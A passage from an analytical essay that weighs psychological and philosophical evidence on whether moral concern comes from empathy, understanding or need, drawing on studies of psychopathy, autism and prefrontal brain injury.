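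This distinction is a problem for the needs view, at least for the version based on coupling. A coupling makes another person's distress unpleasant whether or not one wants it to be. If a man can decide when to share someone's pain, her pain gives him no reason to decide in her favour. The Dutch offenders may have everything needed for a coupling, but a coupling that works only on request wouldn't restrain anybody. A needs theorist could answer that need normally activates it, since people attend closely to those they depend on. That is plausible, but the scanner studies didn't test it, because none of the hands belonged to anyone the participants needed.

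A low propensity for shared feeling can't be enough to make someone callous. *Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014) discusses evidence that autistic people, who are not generally callous, may show the same pattern of fairly normal responses when told to empathize and unusual ones otherwise.

The most useful experiment would test whether telling psychopathic people to empathize changes their behaviour. Researchers could ask them to empathize with a stranger and then give them a private chance to help him at their own expense. If they helped as much as other people do, and kept helping after the instruction ended, that would strongly support the view that understanding produces concern. The view would be much weaker if their brains responded normally but they kept their money.

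### What people report about their own empathy

Most of the evidence on empathy in psychopathy comes from questionnaires. Two meta-analyses from 2022, one by Burghart and Daniela Mier and the other led by Campos, combined this evidence. According to Burghart and colleagues' summary, people with more psychopathic traits reported less cognitive and affective empathy, with only a slightly larger deficit in affective empathy. This doesn't fit the popular view that psychopaths understand feelings perfectly well but don't share them, which would predict a deficit in affective empathy alone.

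The totals don't show differences between traits. The table compares the meta-analysis led by Campos with Campos and colleagues' later survey of 515 adults from the general population.

| Trait | Cognitive empathy, 2022 meta-analysis | Affective empathy, 2022 meta-analysis | Cognitive empathy, 2023 survey | Affective empathy, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanness | lower | lower | lower | lower |
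| Disinhibition | slightly lower | slightly lower | lower | no clear link |
| Boldness | no clear link | lower | higher | lower |
| Primary psychopathy | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Secondary psychopathy | lower, but less so than for primary | lower, but less so than for primary | lower | no clear link |

Only boldness shows the expected mix of good understanding and weak shared feeling. But boldness is mostly about staying calm and confident. Meanness is the trait closest to a lack of concern, and it goes with low scores for both. A bold person may also rate his understanding of others highly because he rates himself highly in general. Mean people's low scores for understanding are hard to interpret too, because someone who doesn't care how others feel has little reason to claim that he tries to see things from their side.

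People in institutions may be especially hard to assess by questionnaire. Burghart and colleagues gave the same questionnaires to 315 people from the community and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital. The patients reported many more psychopathic traits (an average score of 136, against 110), but they did not report significantly lower empathy once the researchers had adjusted for age, sex and education. Their average score for empathic concern was 14.4, against 14.9 in the community. The patients' answers to the questions on that scale were also less consistent with one another than researchers usually want. The scale's internal consistency, which would be 1 if all the questions measured exactly the same thing, was 0.49 among the patients, and the usual minimum is 0.7. The scale is therefore a poor guide to how much these patients cared.

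That study's main aim was to test whether *alexithymia* helps to explain the lack of empathy. People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings and tend to focus on outside events. According to one theory, we use our own feelings to interpret other people's. A woman who sees her friend's lip tremble may feel a tightness in her throat, recognise it as sadness and realise that her friend is sad. If she can't tell sadness from tiredness in herself, she has less evidence of what her friend is feeling. In both groups, the results fitted a path from psychopathy through alexithymia to lower empathy.

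If this is right, part of the problem is a failure to understand oneself. However, participants answered all the questionnaires at one time, so the results can't establish whether alexithymia or psychopathic traits came first. Someone might be bad at naming his own feelings and ignore other people's because he has never taken much interest in feelings. Alexithymia is also more closely related to the impulsive-antisocial side of psychopathy than to the callous side. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* reports something similar in students. In those with impulsive traits, alexithymia seemed to account for a weaker concern about avoiding harm, while those with callous traits were less likely to reject harm in the first place. Confusion about one's own feelings may therefore explain thoughtlessness in some impulsive people better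 than it explains cruelty in callous people.

### Effort on someone else's behalf

People can say on a questionnaire that they feel for the unfortunate without making any effort to help. In 2017, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues used a task in which helping took physical effort. Volunteers chose between resting for a small reward and squeezing a hand-held grip for a larger one. On some trials they kept the reward, and on others it went to an anonymous stranger. They were less willing to make the hardest squeezes for the stranger than for themselves, and when they did agree to work for the stranger, they squeezed less hard. The researchers call this *prosocial apathy*.

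These were ordinary people, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the second premise of the argument from sociopathy. Nearly everyone does less for a stranger than for themselves, and psychopathic people count as lacking concern only if their gap is much wider.

The task would be a good way to find out, because it separates indifference to others from a general reluctance to make an effort. A man who won't squeeze for anyone may be tired or depressed. If he squeezes hard for himself and not at all for the stranger, he understands the reward and can make the effort, but the stranger's gain doesn't motivate him. Experimenters could also test propensity by asking him, on some trials, to think about what the money would mean to the stranger. But the task wouldn't show what caused a wide gap between the two efforts, which could come from a weak response to others' feelings, as Blair would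 expect, or from never having needed or wanted other people much.

### Knowing right from wrong

Blair's account also predicts that people who are little affected by others' distress will distinguish less clearly between hitting someone and breaking a convention, such as a dress code. Children treat the two differently from the age of about three. If a teacher says there is no rule against either, they tend to accept the unconventional clothes but still say that hitting is wrong. Blair thinks this is because only hitting causes distress, whether or not there is a rule against it.

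In 1995 Blair tested this in British secure hospitals, in a study that *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* calls influential. He compared ten psychopathic patients with ten others, and the psychopathic patients hardly distinguished between the two kinds of wrong. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as if they were as serious as hitting, rather than the reverse, and said that these breaches would be wrong even without a rule. Patients who hope to be released have a good reason to condemn everything, which may explain this result.

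Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) therefore changed the test. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them in advance how many of the acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify those acts, so condemning everything no longer helped. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although IQ and some parts of the psychopathy scale did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

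Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. All three groups thought it worse to do the harm with one's own hands, for instance by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley, than from a distance by pulling a switch.

Other studies of dilemmas have found that psychopathic people are more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. A meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement. The findings may differ partly because of how researchers word the question. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they *would* sacrifice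 someone, but no more likely to say that doing so was acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an online study that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and asked others whether society would. It suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in what they think society accepts and in their own standards.

Dilemmas are an odd way to measure concern, since people are in danger on both sides. A man who would push one person off a bridge to save five may care unusually little about the one or unusually much about the five. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* is closer to Blair's theory. The researchers asked people from the general population about physically harming someone and, separately, about frightening someone. Psychopathic traits made little difference to judgements about physical harm, but people with more of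 these traits were more tolerant of frightening others.

This is some of the better evidence that psychopathic people have a shallow understanding of feelings they hardly have themselves. But it concerns what they find acceptable, not how accurately they can predict fear, and a man can know exactly how frightened someone will be and think it doesn't matter.

The title of Cima and colleagues' paper goes further, claiming that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Their experiment supports the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong. But it measured only judgements, so the claim that they don't care rests on what clinicians and courts already knew about these men.

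## How people with psychopathic traits treat those they need

People can say that an act is wrong without giving anything up, so games played for money are a better test of whether they care. Players can give up money for someone else, and researchers can vary how useful that person is to them. If people with psychopathic traits treat others well only when they need them, then instrumental need can produce considerate behaviour without concern. If they treat everyone equally badly, then even instrumental need doesn't change how they behave.

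### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of this research uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) describes a version in which each player has $3 and can keep it (defect) or transfer it to the other player (cooperate). The experimenters double any money transferred.

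| | Partner transfers | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You transfer** | $6 each | $0 for you, $9 for your partner |
| **You keep** | $9 for you, $0 for your partner | $3 each |

You earn $3 more by keeping your money, whatever your partner does, but like Gauthier's two farmers, you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both keep your money. If you will play with the same person again, you have a selfish reason to cooperate, since your partner can return the favour or stop cooperating. You don't have that reason if you play only once and in secret, though you may still care about your partner or want to be fair.

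### Partners worth keeping

In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013) used this version to test whether people with psychopathic traits treat promising partners better than unpromising ones. They put 105 American students in same-sex groups of three strangers, supposedly for a study of small talk. After the students had chatted for ten minutes, the researchers surprised them with the game, and each student made one choice about each of the other two. One person in each group would receive a random payment, so nobody could work out from their own payment what the others had done. The students then filled in the Levenson scale, whose "primary" part measures callousness and manipulation.

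Students cooperated in 136 of 206 choices, or 66%. Those with higher primary scores were more likely to defect when their partner had interrupted them often, or when the conversation hadn't turned up any common ground, such as a mutual acquaintance or the same field of study, that might lead the two to meet again. Gervais and colleagues concluded that people with these traits defect selectively, on those who seem to have little value as future partners.

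The result about common ground is better evidence for this than the result about interrupting. Someone who keeps interrupting may be a poor prospect as a friend, but he is also annoying, and the students may have been retaliating. The common ground result has a weakness too, because people tend to like those who resemble them. A sample of 105 students is also small for testing whether a trait matters more in some situations than in others.

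It is also odd that the high scorers cooperated with promising partners at all. They played the game once and in secret, so a purely calculating player would have kept the money every time. Perhaps they didn't trust the secrecy, or perhaps they didn't calculate and just felt friendlier towards people they might meet again. In the second case, a partner's usefulness affected their motives without their having to think about what they would gain.

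According to PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021), the other students didn't expect high scorers to defect more than anyone else, and didn't defect on them more often. Manson and colleagues found that the students were generally no better than chance at guessing who would defect. This is some evidence against the idea that concern evolved because people can recognise caring friends and choose them. But ten minutes with a stranger is a weak test of that idea, because friends get to know each other over years.

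### Strangers, friends and the threat of punishment

Osumi and Ohira (2017), in *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, varied more directly how useful the other person was to the participant. They asked 348 Japanese students to imagine dividing 1,000 yen with another student, who was either a friend or a stranger they would never deal with again. Each participant made an offer to both the friend and the stranger in two games. In the *dictator game*, the other person has to accept the offer. In the *ultimatum game*, he can reject it, and then neither gets anything.

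The table shows roughly what the reported averages and slopes imply for students one standard deviation below and above the average for primary psychopathy.

| Recipient and game | Low scorer's offer | High scorer's offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who can't refuse | 426 yen | 317 yen | 109 yen |
| Stranger who can refuse | 512 yen | 475 yen | 37 yen |
| Friend who can't refuse | 474 yen | 449 yen | 25 yen |
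| Friend who can refuse | 505 yen | 494 yen | 11 yen |

People who scored high on psychopathic traits were least generous to a stranger who could neither help nor harm them. They offered about 160 yen more to a stranger who could refuse the offer, and about 130 yen more to a friend who could not. Low scorers also offered more in both cases, but the increases were much smaller.

The remaining gaps fit less well with the idea that need makes people with these traits behave like everyone else. High scorers offered significantly less than low scorers did to strangers who could refuse. They also tended to offer less to friends who couldn't refuse, though that result could easily be due to chance. Osumi and Ohira suggest that high scorers have a generally weak sense of fairness. But 475 yen is also a sensible offer for someone who wants to keep a little extra without provoking a refusal, since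 responders reject offers of less than a fifth only about half the time. So the gap between high and low scorers when strangers could refuse is weak evidence that high scorers ignore their need for the other person's agreement.

However, the money was imaginary, and each student saw all four situations, so some may have guessed they were supposed to treat friends better. Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, found no effect of primary psychopathy on offers in either game among 60 British students. But 50 of them were women, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Students with more secondary psychopathic traits (impulsiveness and irresponsibility) favoured people from their own university.

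### Repaying trust in prison

*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) reports several games played with real payments in two Greek prisons. In an anonymous prisoner's dilemma with 105 men, 55% cooperated. Defectors averaged 37.9 on primary psychopathy, and cooperators averaged 33.1. This result fits the students' behaviour towards strangers, but it doesn't test whether a partner's usefulness matters, because the prisoners had no reason to think one partner would be more useful than another.

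Their trust game comes closer to testing this. One man, the sender, could take €10 and leave €10 for another man, the receiver, or trust the receiver with €40. The receiver could then split the €40 equally or keep €35 and leave the sender €5. The sender needed the receiver's cooperation to come out ahead, but by the time the receiver chose, he no longer needed anything from the sender.

Men who trusted their partner and men who didn't had similar psychopathy scores. But receivers who kept the €35 had an average primary psychopathy score of 41.2, against 33.2 for those who shared it equally. So psychopathic traits made a clear difference only once a man had what he wanted and no longer needed his partner. Only 13 of the men who kept the money had usable scores, so the result needs repeating. The researchers also suspected that some prisoners doubted that the research team was independent of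 the prison authorities. Prisoners who thought staff might see their choices had a reason to look generous.

### Playing with the same partner many times

If people with psychopathic traits treat others according to their usefulness, they should behave better when a game has many rounds. The evidence on this is mixed. Andreas Mokros and colleagues had 24 psychopathic patients and 24 other men play repeatedly against a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row. The patients defected more and earned more. They may still have seen the value of a cooperative partner, because a player could defect against this computer every other round without being punished and keep benefiting from its cooperation.

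Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies*, used a similar computer opponent with 192 people, half of whom believed they were playing against a person. Fearless dominance was the only scale that reliably predicted how much people cooperated, and the relation was weak (r = −0.17). Coldheartedness, the scale nearest to a lack of concern, didn't reliably predict it. After each round, players saw a short video of a smiling, sad or neutral face, but the expressions made no clear difference to how much they cooperated.

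*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) reports the most direct test with human partners. The researchers chose 60 male students from the top and bottom quarters of 448 who had filled in the Levenson scale, and had them play 40 rounds in pairs. They expected high scorers to defect more, but found no significant difference. High scorers' odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of low scorers (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.47), so a substantial difference in either direction is still possible.

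High scorers seemed more likely than low scorers to retaliate when a partner defected. Right after a partner's defection, high scorers defected in 78% of cases and low scorers in 68%. When the partner hadn't just defected, high scorers defected in 42% of cases and low scorers in 45%. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that harsh retaliation may keep partners cooperative. If so, high scorers were protecting a useful arrangement. But they may just have been angry, as Gervais's students may have been with people who interrupted them, and nobody asked the players why they retaliated. The difference is also less certain than it looks, because each player made 40 choices and the statistical test seems to treat them all as independent.

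The low scorers defected without provocation nearly half the time, yet they presumably care about people in ordinary life, which is a reason not to read too much into these games. Each point was worth one cent, so two players who cooperated in all 40 rounds would have earned a dollar each. With so little at stake, many students may have treated the game as a contest.

Another problem is that part of the link between psychopathy and selfish play is built into the Levenson scale. It asks people whether they agree with statements such as "Making a lot of money is my most important goal", and someone who agrees will tend to keep money in an experiment. This can't easily explain why high scorers treat some partners better than others, so that pattern is more informative than their overall selfishness.

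### Relatives

Violent offenders show a similar pattern. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic patterns of violent psychopathy*, found that the more psychopathic an offender was, the less closely related he tended to be to his victims. This held after the researchers excluded sexual assaults and offenders who had lived with relatives, so having fewer relatives within reach does not fully explain it.

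Krupp and colleagues think that psychopathy evolved as a strategy for exploiting people outside the family. On the stake model, an offender has most to lose by harming relatives. Psychopathic offenders' victims were less closely related to them than other violent offenders' victims were, but much of the other offenders' violence may have come from family quarrels. A psychopathic man who robs strangers will have less closely related victims on average even if he has no special regard for his family. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Shock Richie.

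### What people with psychopathic traits enjoy in company

People with psychopathic traits may need social connection as well as useful partners. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) asked 505 adults, most of them American, how much they enjoyed different kinds of social contact. The table shows how their answers correlated with total psychopathy scores, both in this sample and in a second sample of 110 men in London.

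| What people say they enjoy | 505 adults | 110 men |
|---|---|---|
| Being cruel to others or using them | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Kind, fair, mutual relationships | −0.45 | −0.19 |
| Frequent sexual relationships | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Letting others take charge | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Parties and group activities | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Admiration and attention | 0.05 | 0.12 |

People with more psychopathic traits enjoyed parties about as much as anyone else, but they reported less pleasure in being kind and fair. In the smaller sample, the lower pleasure was statistically significant only for the affective traits, such as lack of empathy. People with stronger interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, also reported enjoying admiration slightly more, although in the larger sample this link disappeared when the researchers took age into account.

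Foulkes and colleagues call the pattern "inverted" because high scorers seem to enjoy cruelty and dislike kindness. The claim about cruelty is partly circular, since a scale that measures callous treatment will correlate with a scale that measures enjoyment of it. The claim about kindness goes too far, because a negative correlation shows that high scorers enjoy kindness less than other people do, not that they dislike it.

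The London men also pressed a key as fast as they could to win points marked with either a pound sign or Facebook's "Like" symbol. Men with stronger interpersonal traits tended to be faster for the Like relative to the pound (r = 0.27 to 0.30, depending on how likely the reward was). This suggests that approval matters to them, though neither kind of point was worth anything and speed on either task alone wasn't clearly related to these traits. They might want approval for its own sake, which would be an affiliative need, or because people who admire them are easier to use. Foulkes and colleagues lean towards the second, and cite earlier research in which people with more psychopathic traits reported more good deeds in public and fewer anonymous ones.

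### Joining in with laughter

Researchers can study what children want from friendship by observing how they respond to signs of it, such as laughter. O'Nions, Lima and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy*, played recorded laughter to 93 boys aged 11 to 16 while scanning their brains. Afterwards the boys rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each laugh made them want to join in. Disruptive boys with high callous-unemotional traits averaged 3.3, and boys without behaviour problems averaged 4.2. The callous boys could tell real laughter from posed laughter about as well as the others, so they seemed to recognise laughter as an invitation without much wanting to join in. They also showed less activity than the comparison boys in the anterior insula, a brain region also involved in responses to pain.

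However, disruptive boys without the callous traits averaged 3.5, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups, so weak laughter contagion may go with behaviour problems in general. It also isn't enough to make someone callous, since autistic men in *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* also had weaker responses to laughter in brain regions that control movement. Boys who are often in trouble may have learned that other children's laughter isn't meant to include them. O'Nions and colleagues allow that the weak response could be a result of poor relationships as well as a cause.

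Still, the finding adds to Blair's account, which is about distress. A boy who also responds weakly to laughter is missing some of the pleasure of being with people, as well as the discomfort of seeing them hurt.

### Low fear and little pleasure in closeness

In 2019, the psychologists Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner combined these two deficits in a model called STAR, for "sensitivity to threat and affiliative reward". They proposed that callous-unemotional traits develop when a child is low in both sensitivities. A child with low sensitivity to threat isn't much bothered by a raised voice or a frightened face, and one with low sensitivity to affiliative reward gets little pleasure from being cuddled, sharing a joke or pleasing his mother.

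The combination matters because either sensitivity could make up for the lack of the other. A fearless boy who loves being close to his mother may stop hitting his sister because he wants to please his mother. A boy who cares little for closeness but is easily frightened may stop because shouting and crying upset him. A boy with neither sensitivity has much less reason to stop. On this model, both the need for closeness and fearfulness help produce concern.

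The model also suggests that warm parents might protect an at-risk child by making closeness more rewarding. In a 2018 study of 227 pairs of identical twins, Waller and colleagues found that the twin who received more parental warmth tended to have fewer callous-unemotional traits. Genes can't account for a difference between identical twins, but parents may find it easier to be warm towards the more affectionate one. An adoption study of 561 families, led by Luke Hyde, avoids some of these difficulties. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, even though other people were raising them. This inherited risk mattered less when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child.

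Treatment studies would provide stronger evidence because they change how parents behave. Eva Kimonis and colleagues coached parents to be warmer and rely more on rewards with young children who had conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits. The children's callous traits decreased, but the trial included only 23 families and had no comparison group, so some of the children might have improved without the coaching.

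If parental warmth does reduce callousness, this supports the idea that concern can grow out of attachment. But warm parents may also spend more time talking about feelings, which would favour the view that understanding produces concern. To show that closeness produces the concern, researchers would need to find that the children first come to enjoy closeness more and then become more concerned about others.

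### Usefulness and concern

People with psychopathic traits need others for practical ends, and the best evidence suggests that many of them behave better towards people who can help or punish them. They can also want company, sex and admiration, but they seem less interested in close relationships where both people are kind. This fits Richie's remark that he had no need for friends, even though he often found people useful.

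Cooperation that begins because someone is useful could still turn into concern, but then it should continue once the usefulness ends. The receivers in the Greek trust game had no further use for the senders, and those with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to repay them. Osumi and Ohira's students differed most in how they treated a stranger who couldn't refuse their offer. In both cases, the difference is largest where people have the least need to be generous, and generosity would have to come from concern or a sense of fairness.

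A better experiment would have pairs of strangers earn money together for an hour, then privately tell one of them that his partner is leaving for good and has lost her share. He could give her some of his own money anonymously. If people with psychopathic traits cooperated as well as anyone during the hour but gave nothing afterwards, they would have cooperated only for their own gain. If they gave more to their former partner than to a stranger they had never worked with, needing her would have led them to care about her to some extent.

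On present evidence, instrumental need is not enough to produce moral concern. The affiliative version of the needs view fits better, because people with little concern for others also tend to get less pleasure from mutual kindness. But they also tend to share other people's feelings less, which might explain both why they care less and why they enjoy kindness less. Someone who isn't moved by a friend's joy or misery has less reason to enjoy the friendship or to help.

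## Autism, brain injury and the limits of arguing from clinical groups

People with psychopathic traits tend to lack several things at once, including shared feeling, fear and pleasure in mutual kindness, so it is hard to tell which of these concern depends on. Many autistic people, by contrast, find it hard to work out what others think and feel, yet care a great deal about other people and about acting rightly. If this is right, concern can't require being good at taking others' perspectives.

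### Kennett: conscience without empathy

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared the two groups in *Autism empathy and moral agency* (2002). Her argument is roughly as follows:

1. The usual explanation for why psychopaths are amoral is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people are nevertheless conscientious.
4. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral.

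Kennett thinks psychopaths lack "reverence for reason", a disposition to treat moral considerations as reasons for acting. This puts her closer to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason, than to Hume, who based it on feeling.

One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that some help would be better than none, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett believes Sinclair was trying to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be. In *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Bollard (2013) points out that other motives fit equally well. Sinclair may have wanted to do what people normally do when someone cries, or may have been moved by the tears and wanted to give comfort.

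Moral concern requires wanting to comfort someone for that person's sake. Someone who helps purely from duty has a conscience but may not be moved by anyone's welfare. So even if Kennett is right about what makes someone a moral agent, it doesn't follow that autistic people have moral concern.

Bollard's main objection is that "empathy" means different things in the two groups. Psychopaths lack a response to others' feelings, while autistic people mostly have trouble knowing what those feelings are. Sinclair describes this trouble as "not understanding rather than not caring". When the neurologist Oliver Sacks arrived after a long journey to visit Temple Grandin, a well-known autistic woman, she didn't notice that he was tired and thirsty. But she was deeply affected when he told her about a young man whose violent tics had led him to gouge out his own eyes. Jerry, a fourteen-year-old autistic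 boy, left his family in a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel. They searched for him all day, and it hadn't occurred to him that they would worry.

If Bollard is right, Kennett hasn't shown that people can be moral without affective empathy. But Bollard's reply further weakens the view that concern comes from skill in taking perspectives, because Grandin cared as soon as she knew what had happened. She did need to know that the young man had suffered, which is about as much understanding as Nichols thinks concern requires.

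### McGeer: compassion, social order and cosmic order

The philosopher Victoria McGeer agrees with Kennett that autistic people can be moral without much empathy, but doubts that reason alone motivates them. According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, she thinks that many autistic people strongly desire order, because clear rules make a confusing world easier to manage. They use reason to work out how to satisfy this desire. She also thinks that morality can grow out of compassion for others, concern about social position and structure, or concern about one's place in a larger, "cosmic" order. Because these concerns develop differently in different people, people can be moral in different ways. She thinks that not all three seem to be active in psychopaths.

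Kennett replied that the concern with cosmic order might just be the rational disposition to understand what we do and to do what we can understand. She later developed this idea, according to Scholten van Aschat's master's thesis, *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’* (2025). In Kennett's view, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their principles, and this discomfort is different from distress at someone else's suffering. She thinks autistic people feel it strongly and psychopaths hardly at all. The philosopher Heidi Maibom also criticised McGeer. She thought ordinary concern about social structure could explain the love of order, and that it was unclear how a concern with cosmic order would lead to moral action.

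The dispute is mostly about why people follow rules. Someone who loves order could follow a cruel rule as faithfully as a kind one, and neither love of order nor reverence for reason explains why Grandin was so upset about a stranger. Compassion, McGeer's first kind of concern, does explain it, but if compassion is the explanation, autistic people aren't examples of morality without feeling for others.

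These arguments can have unpleasant consequences for the people they describe. In the blog post *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (Critical Neurodiversity, 2020), an autistic author disputes the philosopher Deborah Barnbaum's claim that autistic people aren't full moral agents because they lack empathy.

### Do autistic people care less?

In 2008, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues tested 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, and 18 other adults. They showed the participants photographs of people in emotional situations and asked what those people felt. The autistic adults did worse. But once the researchers told them the answers, they reported about as much feeling for the people in the photographs as the other adults did.

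Bollard also describes an experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did responded and offered comfort as often as other children. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the children who noticed may have been the ones most interested in their parents. Dziobek's experiment avoids this problem because everyone learned the answers, although it relies on what people said they felt.

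Jones and colleagues, who found that callous boys cared less about their victims but weren't significantly worse at mind-reading, gave the same tests to autistic boys. The autistic boys had trouble with mind-reading but said they cared about their victims as much as boys in the comparison group did. This is close to a double dissociation, but the groups were small, and the evidence of caring was again the boys' own reports.

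Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) gave autistic and non-autistic adults the chance to donate to charity, sometimes while someone watched. Non-autistic adults donated more when watched, and autistic adults donated about the same either way, though each group had only about ten people. Yang Hu and colleagues (2021) found that autistic adults were more reluctant than others, even in private, to accept money for themselves if a cause they considered bad would also benefit. The autistic adults in these experiments don't seem to have been protecting their reputations, one of the instrumental needs that might explain good behaviour. But they could have been following a firm rule about money rather than thinking about anyone's welfare.

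Some of the evidence for weak shared feeling in autism may reflect alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings. A meta-analysis by Emily Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) found alexithymia in about 50% of autistic people and 5% of non-autistic people. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults while another person received painful stimulation. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the anterior insula, and autism made no further difference. Researchers who study autistic people without measuring alexithymia could therefore attribute to autism a difficulty that about half of autistic people don't have.

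The two groups in Kennett's comparison also overlap, because one person can have both autistic and psychopathic traits. Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017), in *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, gave 55 healthy adults the film test about the dinner party. Primary psychopathic traits went with more mistakes, particularly in people who also had more autistic traits. (Gillespie and Abu-Akel later reported the opposite for meanness with the same film, so this is another reason to suspect that their later scores are reversed.)

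### Misunderstanding in both directions

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding *each other*. He called this the "double empathy problem". In his view, researchers have treated a difficulty between two groups as a defect in one.

Some experiments support him. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) had people move triangles to express mental states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers found the animations harder to interpret when an autistic person had made them. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had 72 people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people did as well as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost more of the story. When Crompton and others repeated the experiment with 311 people, however, the mixed chains did about as well as the rest. This is further evidence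 that autistic people can communicate effectively, but it doesn't support the idea that the mismatch between groups causes trouble. Passing on a story also requires less insight than working out why someone is hurt.

If Milton is right, autistic people aren't clear examples of people who are bad at taking perspectives, since they may be good at it with each other. But they still often misread the non-autistic people around them, and many care about those people anyway. Likewise, a non-autistic mother may constantly misread her autistic son and love him no less than she loves his sister, whom she understands easily.

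### Brain injury in adults and infants

Researchers can often compare a person before and after a brain injury, but psychopathy and autism usually offer no such earlier period for comparison. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a successful accountant who had a brain tumour removed at 35. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Blair thinks represents how good or bad an outcome would be. EVR remained highly intelligent and did well on social and moral problems that researchers gave him. But after the operation he lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Researchers call this pattern *acquired sociopathy*.

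The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like EVR make normal moral judgements but aren't motivated by them. Miller reports that Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the evidence came mainly from EVR, who had reasoned only about other people's situations, and that his problem might be with making decisions in general. Roskies cited further patients and replied that weak moral motivation could be one part of a wider difficulty. That may be true, but if a man can't choose a restaurant, letting his family down is weak evidence that he has stopped caring about them.

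Janelle Beadle and colleagues (2018) tested concern more directly. They compared eight patients who had damage in this region with healthy people and with people whose brain damage was elsewhere. The eight patients gave less money to someone who seemed to be suffering, which supports the idea that an injury can reduce people's concern for others. But the patients may have given less partly because they underestimated the suffering. Gillespie and colleagues cite studies in which similar patients could work out what others thought but had trouble working out what others felt. Beadle's results therefore don't establish that understanding others is irrelevant.

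Prefrontal damage seems to do more harm when it happens early in life. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. One had been run over by a vehicle, and the other had undergone surgery to remove a tumour. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little guilt. Unlike EVR, they did badly on tests of moral reasoning, where they thought mainly about avoiding punishment. They may never have learned how to treat people, whereas EVR had more than thirty years to learn before his operation.

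That fits Blair's view that children learn to avoid hurting others by connecting harm with distress. It also counts against the idea that a child who depends on good parents will naturally come to care about people, since these two needed their parents as much as any child does. But two cases can't settle much, and an injury in infancy might also reduce a child's pleasure in closeness, in which case the children lacked part of what is necessary on the needs view.

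### Dan, Pete and Jack Abbott

*Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham, 2011) begins with Dan, a popular media figure whose friend, the psychologist Elton McNeil, wrote about him as a case of psychopathy. Dan recalled going to the funeral of his best friend from school, who had died of leukaemia. Everyone else was crying, and he noticed he felt nothing. That night he decided he wouldn't miss his parents or his brothers and sisters either, and added, "I don't need any of them anyway."

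Like Richie, Dan connects not caring about people with not needing them. This fits the view that concern comes from affiliative need, but Dan may have reversed cause and effect. Someone who feels nothing for his family might conclude that he doesn't need them, even while they pay for his food. Dan's account may also be unreliable, because he was a skilled entertainer telling the story as an adult, long after the funeral.

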